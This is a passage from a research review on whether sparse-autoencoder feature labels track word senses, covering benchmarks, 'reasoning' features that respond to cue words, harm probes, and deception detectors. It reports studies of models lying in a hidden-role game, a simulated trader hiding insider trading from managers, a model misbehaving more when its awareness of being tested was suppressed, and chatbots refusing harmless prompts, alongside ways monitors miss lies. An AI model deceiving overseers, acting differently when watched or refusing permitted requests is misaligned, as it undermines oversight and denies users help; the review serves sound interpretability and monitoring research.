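Building hard negatives from ambiguous words predates the study of SAE features. *XSTest* (2023) uses them to test whether chatbots refuse harmless requests because of a frightening word. One of its ten types of safe prompt consists of homonyms. *aiXamine* (2025), a set of safety tests that includes XSTest, gives the example "How can I kill a Python process?" XSTest has 450 prompts in total, made up of 25 of each safe type and a set of unsafe prompts that change the safe ones as little as possible. Without the unsafe prompts, a chatbot that answered everything would get full marks. But like the tests of word sense disambiguation, XSTest scores a model's answers rather than its features.

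*SAGE* (2026) tests whether a system can match words to images. Each question has nine wrong images, and for verbs these can include hard negatives, which are pictures of the verb's other senses. There are few of them, because the source data has pictures for few alternative senses, so random images fill the remaining places. An overall score on such a test mostly reflects the easy cases.

Opposites are another kind of hard negative. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested a neuron that GPT-4 had described as responding to "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". When the researchers replaced each adjective meaning "minor" with its opposite, the neuron still responded strongly. They also inspected 100 descriptions whose neurons had fired where they shouldn't, and opposites caused the error in at least six, such as *above* for a neuron described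 as detecting *below*. Testing with the riverside passages wouldn't reveal this error, so a label that names one end of a scale also needs a set of passages for the other end.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a large benchmark for features, builds hard negatives from ambiguous words. It uses 500 Neuronpedia labels for each of four SAEs, two for Gemma 2 2B and two for Gemma 2 9B, and measures how well each labelled feature detects the concept in its label, compared with simpler methods.

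GPT-4o-mini wrote the test passages. For each label, it listed up to ten closely related words and another common meaning of each. It discarded any meaning that overlapped at all with the label, then wrote passages using the words in their remaining meanings. For "financial institutions", this could produce a passage about a river bank. The positive passages had to express the concept while avoiding the label's own words where possible, so they also partly test a change of wording.

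This procedure differs from the test of a single label in two ways. It takes the ambiguous words from the label rather than from the feature's activity, so if a feature responds to an unexpected spelling, the procedure may never test that spelling in another sense. The benchmark also does not test closely related senses, because GPT-4o-mini kept only "entirely unrelated" meanings.

The scores are AUROCs, averaged over the four SAEs:

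| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 |
| SAE feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 |
| Word counts | 0.914 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 |

Difference in means subtracts the average activation on negative examples from the average on positive ones, and uses the result as a direction. With only 144 training examples per concept, it did far better than the SAE feature whose label names the concept. Yet the same SAEs usually contained another feature that did nearly as well as difference in means. Much of the problem therefore seems to be the labels rather than the features. Wu and colleagues partly agree, and say that automatic labels tend to describe single tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

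The success of the better-chosen features doesn't show that they separate senses. Word counts did just as well, and their only information about meaning is which words occur together. Wu and colleagues attribute this to statistical patterns in text written by language models. The training examples also contained no hard negatives, so the selection didn't favour features that stay inactive when "bank" means a river bank.

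*AxBench* gives no separate score for its hard negatives, and the average can hide a complete failure on them. Suppose that a third of the negatives use *bank* to mean a riverside, every positive passage contains *bank*, and a feature responds only to that spelling. It rates every positive above the ordinary negatives and ties with the hard ones, so its AUROC is

$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{2} \approx 0.83$$

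The feature's AUROC on the hard negatives alone would be 0.5, no better than guessing. Wu and colleagues released their data, so anyone could calculate this second figure for the real features.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replied to a different part of the benchmark, which measures how well a feature steers what the model writes. They labelled features of Gemma 2 with the tags people had given to posts on the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. Features labelled this way steered the model almost as well as LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning. This supports the idea that poor labels had limited the SAEs' performance, but it doesn't show that the new labels describe what activates a feature in each sense of a word. A feature could match a tag only if it was active on more than 5% of the tokens in a post, which favours features for topics over those for single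 words.

### Inserting typical words into other text

The most thorough attempt to prove labels wrong concerns reasoning rather than ambiguous nouns. Several research groups had compared text in which a model works through a problem with ordinary text, and described the features that were much more active on the former as "reasoning features". But such text is also full of typical words, like *wait*, *but* and *let's*. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether these features respond to the reasoning or to the words. (This is a different team from the Ma and colleagues who compared English homonyms.)

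They required a genuine reasoning feature to be more active on reasoning than on other text, to stay inactive on other text that merely contains phrases typical of reasoning, and to stay active when the reasoning is reworded. The second condition tests the same words with a different meaning, and the third tests the same meaning in different words.

Ma and colleagues used six open models with between 2 and 12 billion parameters. The reasoning text came from worked solutions to hard mathematics problems and from a collection of general questions with written-out reasoning. The ordinary text came mostly from the web. For each combination of model, layer and reasoning text, they ranked the features by Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the typical variation within each group. In nearly every case they kept the top 100 as candidates.

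For each candidate, they found the tokens that activated it most strongly and inserted a few of them into ordinary passages of 64 tokens. They did this in eight ways, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering them through the passage, or adding a typical three-word phrase. They then compared 500 altered passages with 500 unaltered ones and classified the feature by the largest $d$ that any of the eight methods produced. Some of the results, each for 100 candidates, were:

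| Model, layer and reasoning text | Large effect ($d \geq 0.8$) | Medium (0.5 to 0.8) | Small (0.2 to 0.5) | Little or none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 27, mathematics | 66 | 9 | 14 | 11 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 17, mathematics | 54 | 10 | 15 | 21 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22, mathematics | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19, general | 25 | 14 | 20 | 41 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 13, general | 1 | 7 | 35 | 57 |

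Ma and colleagues found that between 45% and 90% of candidates responded to the inserted tokens across their 14 main configurations. In the other eight, which used older models or different rankings, the range was 43% to 96%.

Two other findings suggest that many candidates respond to wording. In each main configuration, between 30 and 78 of the 100 candidates got more than half of their total activation from just 30 tokens. The two kinds of reasoning text also produced largely different lists of candidates. In the Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features for mathematics were also in the top 100 for general questions, although a feature for reasoning itself should appear in both.

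### How much do the insertions prove?

Chance should produce few false positives, even though each feature is classified by the strongest of eight results. With 500 passages in each group, the standard error of $d$ is about 0.06 for a feature that doesn't respond at all. Such a feature would reach 0.2 in at least one of eight independent attempts less than 1% of the time.

A more serious problem is that there is no comparison with random tokens. Any three stray words at the start of a passage make it odd, and a feature might respond to the oddness. Putting tokens at the start was the most effective method for 69.7% of the features in the one configuration for which Ma and colleagues give a breakdown. Inserting three random words in the same place would show how much of the effect depends on the particular tokens.

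The total also includes small effects. Over the 14 main configurations, 74% of candidates responded to some degree, 56% had at least a medium effect, and 44% had a large one. If activations followed a normal distribution, a small effect, with a $d$ of 0.2, would mean that a random altered passage activates the feature more than a random unaltered one 56% of the time, compared with 50% for no effect. A large effect, with a $d$ of 0.8, would raise this to only 71%. In Gemma 2 2B, which is closer to the models used in most other experiments on features, large effects almost disappeared.

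Ma and colleagues also compare the strength of activation in one configuration, layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B with mathematics:

| Text | Mean activation | Median activation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 416.5 | 26.2 |
| Ordinary, with tokens inserted | 549.8 | 68.5 |
| Reasoning | 558.3 | 144.2 |

They conclude that inserting the tokens raises activation to the level seen on real reasoning. The mean activations support this, but a few very active features dominate those means. The inserted tokens closed only about a third of the gap when measured by the median.

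The hardest objection is that a word can be good evidence of a behaviour. People and models often write *wait* when they notice a mistake, so a feature that detects second thoughts could reasonably respond to a *wait* inserted into a passage about gardening, where nothing indicates that the word means "delay". Inserting a token shows that the token is enough to activate the feature, but not that the feature responds to the token regardless of its sense. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that wording and reasoning are closely connected, and don't treat them as competing explanations.

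A sentence in which the word clearly has its other sense avoids this objection. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang et al., 2026) contrasts "Please wait by the entrance", which contains "wait" but no change of plan, with "The route is blocked; let's return and try another", which has a change of plan but not the word. Adding "Wait, that can't be right", which has both, and an unrelated sentence, which has neither, would give an example for each of the four sets for a feature labelled "backtracking".

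### Counterexamples and paraphrases

Ma and colleagues ran a second test on candidates that had not responded to inserted tokens, using up to 20 from each configuration. Gemini 3 Pro received each feature's strongest tokens and examples and guessed what pattern the feature detects. It then wrote passages that fitted the pattern but involved no reasoning, and paraphrases that kept the reasoning but avoided the pattern. A passage without reasoning counted against the feature if it reached half the highest activation on the original examples, and a paraphrase did if it stayed below a twentieth of that maximum. Gemini wrote five new texts of each kind per round and could revise its guess between rounds. It stopped after ten rounds, or once three texts of each kind had counted against the feature.

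None of the 248 features in the main experiments passed. One feature in Gemma 3 4B had been active on passages that planned an answer to a question about AI. Gemini found that the feature responded to sentences that began with "To" and went on to use words like *first* and *need*, including advice to hikers on crossing a mountain pass. Another feature responded to *separately* and *individually*, whether the text was about multiplication or packing china.

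These examples are persuasive about wording, but some of the classifications are debatable. "I need to wrap the plates separately" is part of a plan, and planning could count as a simple kind of reasoning. Some of the paraphrases also seem to change more than the words. In one original, the writer works out a length of time step by step, while the paraphrase describes how to calculate it and states that this gives the total. A feature for working through a problem might correctly be inactive on that paraphrase. Ma and colleagues don't report asking people whether the paraphrases still contained the reasoning.

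The test is also very demanding. A feature that misses one paraphrase in ten would miss at least three in 50 attempts 89% of the time, although most people would call it a good detector. But about three quarters of the features for which Ma and colleagues report the number of rounds failed within two rounds, so Gemini needed at most ten texts of each kind for them. This suggests that they failed often. Running the same procedure on a feature whose label everyone agrees is correct, such as one for Korean text, would show whether any feature can pass.

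Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, used a gentler test and got much milder results. GPT-4.1-mini read 15 short texts that activated a feature and wrote ten similar ones, without seeing a label. The researchers then counted how many of the new texts activated the feature. Among 1,347 features of Gemma 2 2B with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) activated on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. These 82 features had apparently excellent labels, yet missed at least half of the texts that their examples would lead a reader to expect them to activate on.

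Tian and colleagues had human raters check the texts that had failed to activate a feature. The raters found 79% of them indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% for other real examples, so most of the failures weren't caused by badly written texts. But the instructions didn't require new words. For a feature whose examples all mention watermelons, the new texts mentioned watermelons too, so a feature that responds only to the word's spelling would pass easily. Probably more than 6% of features would fail if the wording had to change.

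Wang and colleagues used features of Qwen3.5-9B to look for backtracking in passages without typical cue words like *wait*. Two SAEs trained in the usual way on single tokens detected under 5% of the backtracking passages, while an SAE trained on activations averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens detected 66%. The model's activations thus contain information about backtracking even when the cue words are missing, but the ordinary SAEs mostly missed it. However, a feature for a whole passage can't show which sense a particular word has.

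Ma and colleagues also tried strengthening three of the top candidates in Gemma 3 12B. Accuracy on competition mathematics problems fell or stayed the same, and accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%. They describe the changes as minimal or negative, but 13.6% is a large drop and is worse than guessing among four options, so strengthening the features probably disrupted the model's output. As Ma and colleagues say, steering is a poor guide to whether a feature represents reasoning.

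### Why sparsity might favour a cue

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for expecting SAEs to find typical words rather than reasoning. In their simplified model, the activation vector for a piece of reasoning has two parts:

$$h = a v_1 + b g$$

The direction $v_1$ is a cue that is always present, such as the word *wait*. The vector $g$ stands for everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next. It is random, with an average squared length of 1, and is spread evenly over $n$ other directions at right angles to each other and to $v_1$. The SAE has a feature for every one of these directions, so it could reconstruct $h$ perfectly if it were not penalised for using them all.

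Feature activations $z$ minimise the usual combination of error and sparsity:

$$\lVert h - Wz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

Because the directions are at right angles, each one can be solved separately. The best activation is the true value moved towards zero by $\lambda/2$, or exactly zero if the true value was smaller than that. The cue loses $\lambda/2$ once. The varied part is divided among $n$ directions, each with a typical size of $b/\sqrt{n}$, and when $n$ is large nearly all of these fall below the cutoff. Ma and colleagues prove that the energy recovered from the varied part, meaning the sum of its squared activations, is on average at most

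$$b^2 \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\, \frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda \sqrt{n}}{2b}$$

Take $\lambda/b = 0.2$, so the cutoff is $0.1b$:

| Number of varied directions | Typical size of each | Upper bound on recovered energy | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $0.1b$ | $0.48b^2$ | $0.15b^2$ |
| 1,000 | $0.03b$ | $0.002b^2$ | $0.0002b^2$ |

The exact values come from a formula in the proof. The varied part starts with energy $b^2$ in both cases. A cue with $a = b$ also starts with energy $b^2$ and keeps $0.81b^2$, however many other directions there are.

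The result is weaker for SAEs that keep a fixed number of features active. Ma and colleagues prove a similar bound for these SAEs, but with 50 active features and 1,000 directions, it allows up to 86% of the varied energy to remain. They also stress that the theorem describes how activations are chosen for a given set of directions, not how an SAE learns those directions during training.

The main weakness is the assumption that $g$ averages to zero, which means that different pieces of reasoning in the model have nothing in common except the cue. If language models had a direction for "reconsidering a plan" that was present whenever they backtracked, it would be as stable as the word *wait*, and the SAE would keep it just as easily. The mathematics doesn't require $v_1$ to be a word. The theorem shows that sparsity favours what is constant over what varies, but experiments are needed to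 find out whether the constant part is a spelling or a meaning.

The theorem gives little reason to expect a problem with the senses of *bank*. Uses of the word to mean a lender could easily share a direction for that sense, which would then survive as well as the spelling does. The argument is stronger for behaviours that take many forms but have a few typical words. These behaviours may include deception as well as reasoning.

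## How do such errors mislead a search for dangerous or deceptive behaviour?

A search of feature labels for dangerous or deceptive behaviour can raise false alarms by returning features that are active on harmless text, and it can also miss the behaviour. Ambiguous words cause some of the false alarms. The misses have more to do with behaviour that has no typical vocabulary, since a model can lie without using any word about lying.

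### How people search labels

A user searches Neuronpedia or a similar tool for a term such as "deception" or "weapons", and the tool returns the features whose labels match. The user then watches when those features are active, or steers the model by strengthening or weakening them. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) searched for "deception", "dishonesty", "manipulation" and "falsehood" among the labels of an SAE for Gemma 2 with about 16,000 features. They also picked more than 100 features of the larger Llama 3.3 70B from a dashboard run by the company Goodfire.

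Developers use labelled features to audit their own models. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic examined whether the model could tell when someone was testing it. *Tim Hua's Shortform* notes that features related to evaluations, including one labelled "AI safety", became active more often over the later stages of training. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report for the model, covers experiments that inhibited the model's representations of being tested, both in honeypot scenarios, which tempt a model to misbehave, and in longer auditing conversations. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, a news article, reports that the model then mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models.

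Suppressing the features changed the model's behaviour in the direction expected from their labels, which supports the labels. But steering doesn't show what activates a feature. A feature labelled "AI safety" might be active because the model recognises a test, or because the text concerns AI safety. In either case, suppressing it could make the model talk less about tests. Measuring the feature on ordinary work emails about AI safety, and on tests about unrelated subjects, would help distinguish these explanations.

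Anthropic's 2026 audit of Claude Mythos Preview used features on a larger scale. According to *Section 4b*, part of an online summary of that model's system card, an automated pipeline periodically sampled transcripts from training and identified features for concepts such as deception, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores the model) and distress. *White-Box Interpretability*, another page of the summary, lists labels such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". It adds that the researchers used gradient attribution to find the features that mattered causally. This method estimates how much a small change in a feature would alter the output, so it has the same limitation as steering. A feature labelled "strategic manipulation" could strongly affect a reply about a novel's villain even when the model is not manipulating anyone.

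### Four kinds of error

The villain is one of several cases in which a label and a behaviour come apart:

| Error | Label | Text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated meaning | "killing" | "How do I kill a Python process?" | False alarm |
| Related sense | "dangerous viruses" | "My laptop has caught a virus" | False alarm, or an alarm about the wrong danger |
| Mention of the behaviour | "deception" | "The court heard how he had deceived investors" | False alarm |
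| Behaviour without its usual words | "deception" | "I am a Liberal", from a player who secretly leads the Fascists | Miss |

Only the first two are errors of word sense, and they are hard to tell apart. *XSTest*, the test of chatbot refusals, counts killing a process as homonymy, though linguists would more likely call it a metaphor, and so a related sense. *Arms* is a clearer homonym, since limbs and weapons are unrelated. The distinction hardly matters to someone monitoring threats of violence, because neither terminating a program nor moving one's arms is violent.

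The computer virus is harder to classify. It is a false alarm for a team looking for biological weapons, but a request to write one could itself be dangerous. The team would then have found real harm for the wrong reason, and might count it as evidence that the label is accurate.

In the court report, *deceived* has its ordinary sense, so even a feature that distinguished every sense of the word perfectly would still be active there, and "deception" would be a fair label for it. The mistake is to read the label as a description of what the model is doing, which is easy to do because a short phrase can name either a topic or an act.

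### When a harmless word triggers a refusal

A chatbot that refuses a harmless request because of a frightening word makes a similar error in its behaviour. *XSTest* measured how often this happened in 2023. With 25 harmless prompts of each type, one prompt is 4 percentage points. The table gives full refusals followed by partial ones, in which the model both declined and helped:

| Type of harmless prompt | Example | Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | GPT-4 |
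|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homonyms | Where to buy a can of coke | 28% + 24% | 8% + 8% | 0% |
| Figurative language | Making one's wife explode with laughter | 12% + 68% | 4% + 32% | 0% |
| Safe contexts | Building a weapon in Minecraft | 96% + 4% | 60% + 12% | 0% + 4% |
| Definitions | What LSD is | 40% + 16% | 4% + 0% | 4% + 0% |
| All ten types | | 38% + 21.6% | 14% + 15.6% | 6.4% + 2% |

The researchers blame lexical overfitting, in which models react to certain words regardless of the rest of the prompt. With its original system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation), Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 prompts about games, sport and other safe contexts, but only seven of the homonym prompts. It mostly recognised that the context was safe and refused anyway. With figurative language, it usually refused the literal request and then answered the intended one.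 Better sense disambiguation would not have prevented these refusals, because the model had already worked out the right meaning.

*XSTest* also can't show whether a model recognises harmful requests that lack the usual vocabulary. Its unsafe prompts differ so little from the safe ones that many of them keep the alarming word, so a model that refused every prompt with such a word would do well on them.

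Newer models rarely fail on these prompts. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, gave six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google several public sets of harmless prompts in August 2026. Jordan counted a refusal only when two other models agreed that the reply was one, and counted separately the prompts that a provider's own classifier blocked. Among the six, only Claude Opus 5 had a substantial rate of such blocks:

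| Test set | Prompts | Refused by the model, range over six models | Refused by Opus 5 | Blocked before or during Opus 5's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 0.4% to 2.8% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 1,319 | 6.2% to 32.8% | 6.2% | 17.4% |
| FalseReject | 1,187 | 15.2% to 45.2% | 15.7% | 13.0% |

For three of the six models, the XSTest figure amounts to a single prompt. XSTest has been public since 2023, so developers may have trained their models on it or on similar prompts. The newer sets still cause many refusals, but they aren't limited to ambiguous words, and some of their prompts may be borderline rather than harmless. These refusals show that apparent danger still misleads models, but they don't show that word senses are the reason.

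The last column matters more for monitoring. On OR-Bench-Hard, the classifier stopped nearly three times as many harmless prompts as Opus 5 refused. A separate detector can therefore produce more false alarms than the model it protects.

### Do harm probes learn trigger words?

Some detectors read a model's activations directly. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025; a different team from the Wang and colleagues who studied backtracking) tested probes that classify a prompt as harmful or harmless from the activations at its last token. They used Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, and trained each probe on one collection of harmful prompts and one of ordinary instructions.

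The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same collections, but they caught between 0% and 43% of harmful prompts from two other collections. Larger models didn't help. With one training set, the probe for Llama 3.1 8B caught 42% of the prompts in the AdvBench collection, and the probe for the 70B version caught 17%.

Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by having GPT-4o replace the harmful content in each prompt with something benign while keeping its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified between 63% and 92% of these harmless prompts as harmful. When GPT-4o then rephrased some of the altered prompts, the rate fell to between 0% and 17%. The probes also classified 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts as harmful. Wang and colleagues conclude that probes learn both trigger words and patterns of instruction.

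The evidence that the probes respond to patterns is stronger than the evidence that they respond to trigger words. The altered prompts set off alarms without their trigger words about as often as the XSTest prompts did. XSTest's prompts are all short questions, and many harmful prompts have the same form, so the form alone could explain the alarms. Testing harmless short questions without alarming words would show how much the words add. Some probes may also have been reacting to odd English in the substitutions. GPT-4o was instructed to use benign words that sounded or looked like the originals, and the instructions gave "lauder clothes" as a replacement for "launder money". Rephrasing would have removed the odd English.

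Their comparison with a naive Bayes classifier is also weaker than it looks. The classifier, which uses only counts of words and short phrases, did nearly as well as the probes on the original collections. Vocabulary is therefore enough to tell the collections apart, but the probes could have reached the same accuracy another way. The first-layer result is stronger evidence, because probes there were 94% to 98% accurate even though the model had made little use of context by that point. The collections must differ in some shallow way that a probe can exploit.

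The models did much better than the probes. When the researchers asked three models whether a prompt was harmful, the models were right about at least 96.5% of the prompts in each of four collections. So a model can recognise harm that a probe on its activations misses. Like the "reasoning" features that responded to inserted words, these probes seem to have learned whatever most easily separated the examples.

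### Why rare harm makes false alarms worse

Harmful requests are usually rare, which makes even a modest rate of false alarms costly. Suppose a service receives 100,000 prompts. Fifty are harmful, and 1,000 use *kill* harmlessly, in phrases like "kill a process" and "kill time". A detector catches 95% of the harmful prompts and fires on 60% of the harmless uses of *kill*, the middle of the range that Wang and colleagues found on XSTest. It never fires on anything else. The share of its alarms that are correct is

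$$\frac{0.95 \times 50}{0.95 \times 50 + 0.60 \times 1000} = \frac{47.5}{647.5} \approx 7\%$$

Someone checking the alarms would read about 14 prompts for every harmful one. Catching all 50 harmful prompts would raise the share of correct alarms to only 8%. Separating the senses of *kill* would help much more. If the detector fired on only 5% of the harmless uses, it would raise 50 false alarms instead of 600, and 49% of its alarms would be correct.

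The usual measures can hide the problem. The first detector classifies 99.4% of all prompts correctly, but a detector that never fired would score 99.95%. A test set with similar numbers of harmful and harmless prompts is also misleading. With 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, as in XSTest, the first detector would raise 190 correct alarms and 150 false ones, so 56% of its alarms would be correct.

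The example overstates how well the better detector would do, because a real one would sometimes fire on other text too. False alarms on one in a thousand of the remaining prompts would add 99 alarms and lower the share of correct ones from 49% to 24%. Prompts without ambiguous words can easily produce most of the false alarms, which is one reason to be cautious about relying on word senses to fix the problem.

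The example also assumes that the detector catches nearly all harmful prompts. If half of them avoided the usual words and the detector missed them, nobody reading only the alarms would notice.

### Lies that left deception features silent

DeLeeuw and colleagues looked for misses of this kind. They adapted *Secret Hitler*, a party game in which players with hidden loyalties try to win an election. Each model played the Fascist Leader, who would win if elected president, and received a made-up transcript of five rounds and part of a sixth. The other players demanded to know whether the model was a Liberal or a Fascist. The rules banned lying in speeches, but nobody enforced the ban.

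All 38 models lied at least once. The researchers then examined the features they had found by keyword in Gemma 2. Those labelled "deception and betrayal", "falsehoods in political speech", "deception and manipulation" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive in most of the examples. Only a feature for secrecy was reliably active. The deception features were also mostly inactive on transcripts from an earlier study, in which a simulated stock trader hid from its managers that it had used inside information.

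Steering did little better. In a version of the game with snails and slugs in place of political parties, Llama 3.3 70B kept claiming to be a snail when researchers turned the deception features down as far as the dashboard allowed. It lied at both the lowest and the highest setting of a feature labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods". Turning down a feature labelled "bananas and banana-related concepts" did stop the model from mentioning bananas.

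There were three exceptions. Suppressing three features at once occasionally stopped the lies, but also made the replies much less coherent. Strengthening a feature labelled "people falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie on prompts it otherwise answered honestly. The third exception was a feature that a search for "deception" would not have returned. It was labelled "articles and linking words in formal declarations", and at full strength it produced guilty admissions that read like public apologies.

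The study is preliminary, as DeLeeuw and colleagues acknowledge. They had no computing budget, ran only 2 to 30 trials per model, and lost some records when a website closed. If a model lied in both of its two trials, the 95% interval for its true rate of lying extends down to 16%. The prompt told models to play ruthlessly and care only about winning, so the lies weren't spontaneous. Some models were compressed, which may have changed their activations. The main text describes the deception features as dormant without giving counts, but an appendix describes two of them as "consistently flagged", which may only mean that the keyword search kept returning them.

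### Why were the features silent?

DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest that the labels were inaccurate, or that deception is spread over computations that no single feature captures. A simpler explanation is that the labels accurately described features for text about deception. "I am a Liberal" isn't about deception, so a feature for text about betrayal wouldn't be expected to activate on it. The banana result fits this explanation, because talking about bananas involves certain words and ideas, whereas lying doesn't require any mention of lying.

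Bluffing is also part of the game, so a model could represent what it says as a move in the game rather than as deceiving anyone. A feature for real deception would then correctly stay inactive. That wouldn't explain the simulated stock trader, but the researchers looked at only a few selected examples of that case.

The steering results have other possible explanations. An SAE may divide deception among many features, so that the model can still lie when one of them is turned down. Or the features that control lying may also be needed to play the game at all. The researchers raise this possibility, and it would explain why the replies became incoherent the few times the lies stopped.

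Matched passages, like those used to test *bank*, can also test a feature that is supposed to detect lies. One model is a Liberal and another is the Fascist Leader. Both say "I am a Liberal", but only the second is lying, so the feature should be active only for the second. Its activity on the rules of the game, which mention deception and lying several times, would show whether it responds to the topic. Reporting its activity separately for the rules, the true statement and the false one would distinguish most of these explanations.

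In another experiment, the researchers ignored labels and used overall patterns of feature activity. They gave 149 prompts that offered a chance of insider trading to a version of Llama 70B, and the patterns distinguished when the model traded from when it refused. They take this as a sign that unlabelled features are more useful than labelled ones. But the features that differed most had labels such as "financial trading transactions" and "trade execution code patterns", which describe text that naturally appears in a reply that places a trade but not in a refusal. The features may have detected the trade rather than anything deceptive about it.

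### Do sparse features help to detect lies?

A detector that uses every feature and no labels should do well if poor labels are the whole problem. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested this with Gemma 2 27B in *Beyond Liars' Bench*. They trained the same detectors once on the raw activations of layer 31 and once on the 131,072 SAE features for that layer. They used 1,000 training responses from a dataset that covers lies of fabrication, omission and exaggeration, then tested the detectors on four other kinds of lie.

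The middle columns of this table show AUROC averaged over six detectors, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and a positive case is a deceptive response. The last column is for a detector trained on half of the test set itself:

| Lie in the test | Raw activations | SAE features | Trained on the test set (raw / SAE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading someone about itself, such as whether it is human | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.92 / 0.92 |
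| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.77 / 0.78 |
| Choosing wrong answers to questions about hazardous topics | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.61 / 0.61 |
| Denying that it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.79 / 0.76 |

(The published averages run from 0.42 to 0.67 because they include the detector in the last column.)

SAE features did about as well as raw activations, and neither did well. Moustafa and colleagues didn't test whether the small differences between them were significant. The last column shows that the activations contain information that separates lies from honest answers within each test. Detectors trained on other lies mostly failed to find it, so better labels alone would not have solved the problem.

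A score below 0.5 means the detectors tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents a plain fabrication in the opposite way to a false denial of dangerous knowledge. The cause could also be more superficial. In that test, the model lies by denying knowledge and answers honestly by claiming it. If the fabrications in the training data were mostly confident claims, a detector that had learned to associate confidence with lying would get these answers backwards. The researchers acknowledge that differences between training and test data probably contributed.

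They also trained detectors for another model, Mistral Small 3.1, on one type of lie at a time. The best type to train on depended on the test and the layer, and a mixture of all three was never the best. "Deception" may therefore be too broad a label for any single feature, even if the word has only one sense.

### Labels as a starting point

Defenders of label search can reply that a label is a guide to where to look, not a finding, and that a careful user then reads the passages that activate the feature and tests its effects. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, built a tool for this purpose, for experts who want to inspect features before using them in work such as safety audits. Three language models each write a label for every feature, and three measures score each label. Experts then sort some of the features into categories, and software uses their judgments to categorise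 the rest. In a case study, three experts used the tool on 16,384 features.

One category, "missed syntax", is for labels that leave out a shared surface pattern, such as part of a word, and another, "missed context", is for labels that leave out a shared topic or tone. If a feature responds to every *bank* but is labelled "financial institutions", the label belongs in the first category. But if all the feature's strongest examples are about lenders, the three models will probably give the same wrong label, and the experts will not notice the error. Kim and colleagues add the scores because the models may share biases, but scores based on ordinary text can miss the same error.

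Checking features by hand also takes time. Kim and colleagues note that earlier studies typically inspected about a hundred, while an SAE may have 262,144. They add that Neuronpedia's search gives little guidance on which features to inspect for failures.

The reply works much better against false alarms than against misses. Someone who reads the text that activates a "killing" feature will soon find passages about killing Python processes, and someone who reads the transcripts flagged by a "deception" feature will notice the court reports. Misses are harder to notice because a search doesn't show the features it failed to return, and nobody reads a transcript because a feature did not activate on it. A user could check every result for "deception" and still not find the feature for formal declarations.

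Finding such features means starting from the behaviour instead of the label. *SAFER* (2025) does this for a reward model, which scores responses during training. It compares the responses people preferred with those they rejected in a safety dataset, and selects the features whose activity differs most. GPT-4o then rates each one's relevance to safety, and the method keeps those with the top rating. The first step can find a feature whatever its label, but the second could discard it if GPT-4o judges relevance from the same kind of examples that produced the misleading labels. The comparison also has the same weakness as the insider trading experiment, because safe and unsafe responses usually differ in wording too. Pairs with nearly the same wording, like the true and false claims to be a Liberal, would reduce that problem.

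## Can the mixing of senses be removed, and does removing it help?

Researchers can reduce the mixing of senses in small models, but so far this has helped very little. Filtering out neurons that don't distinguish between senses raised word sense disambiguation accuracy by 1.5 percentage points and made edits to a model's knowledge slightly more selective. Several new sparse autoencoder (SAE) designs are meant to separate meaning from wording, but their developers seem to have tested none of them on word senses.

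### Switching off the neurons for one sense

Ait Hou and Hwa tested whether damaging the neurons selective for one sense of a word would leave the other sense intact. They used mean ablation, which replaces a neuron's activation with its average over the dataset. Suppose a neuron is usually near 1 but reaches 3 when *bank* means a lender. Setting it to 1 removes that signal in "savings bank" and changes almost nothing in "river bank".

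For 53 words in GPT-2, they ablated 142 neurons at a time at the position of the ambiguous word. They then measured the change in perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step, so a rise means worse predictions. Specificity is the size of the difference between the changes for the two senses:

| Neurons ablated | Specificity | Change for sense A | Change for sense B |
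|---|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | 0.66 | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for sense B | 2.52 | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Sense-blind | 0.24 | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | 0.32 | −0.64 | −0.32 |

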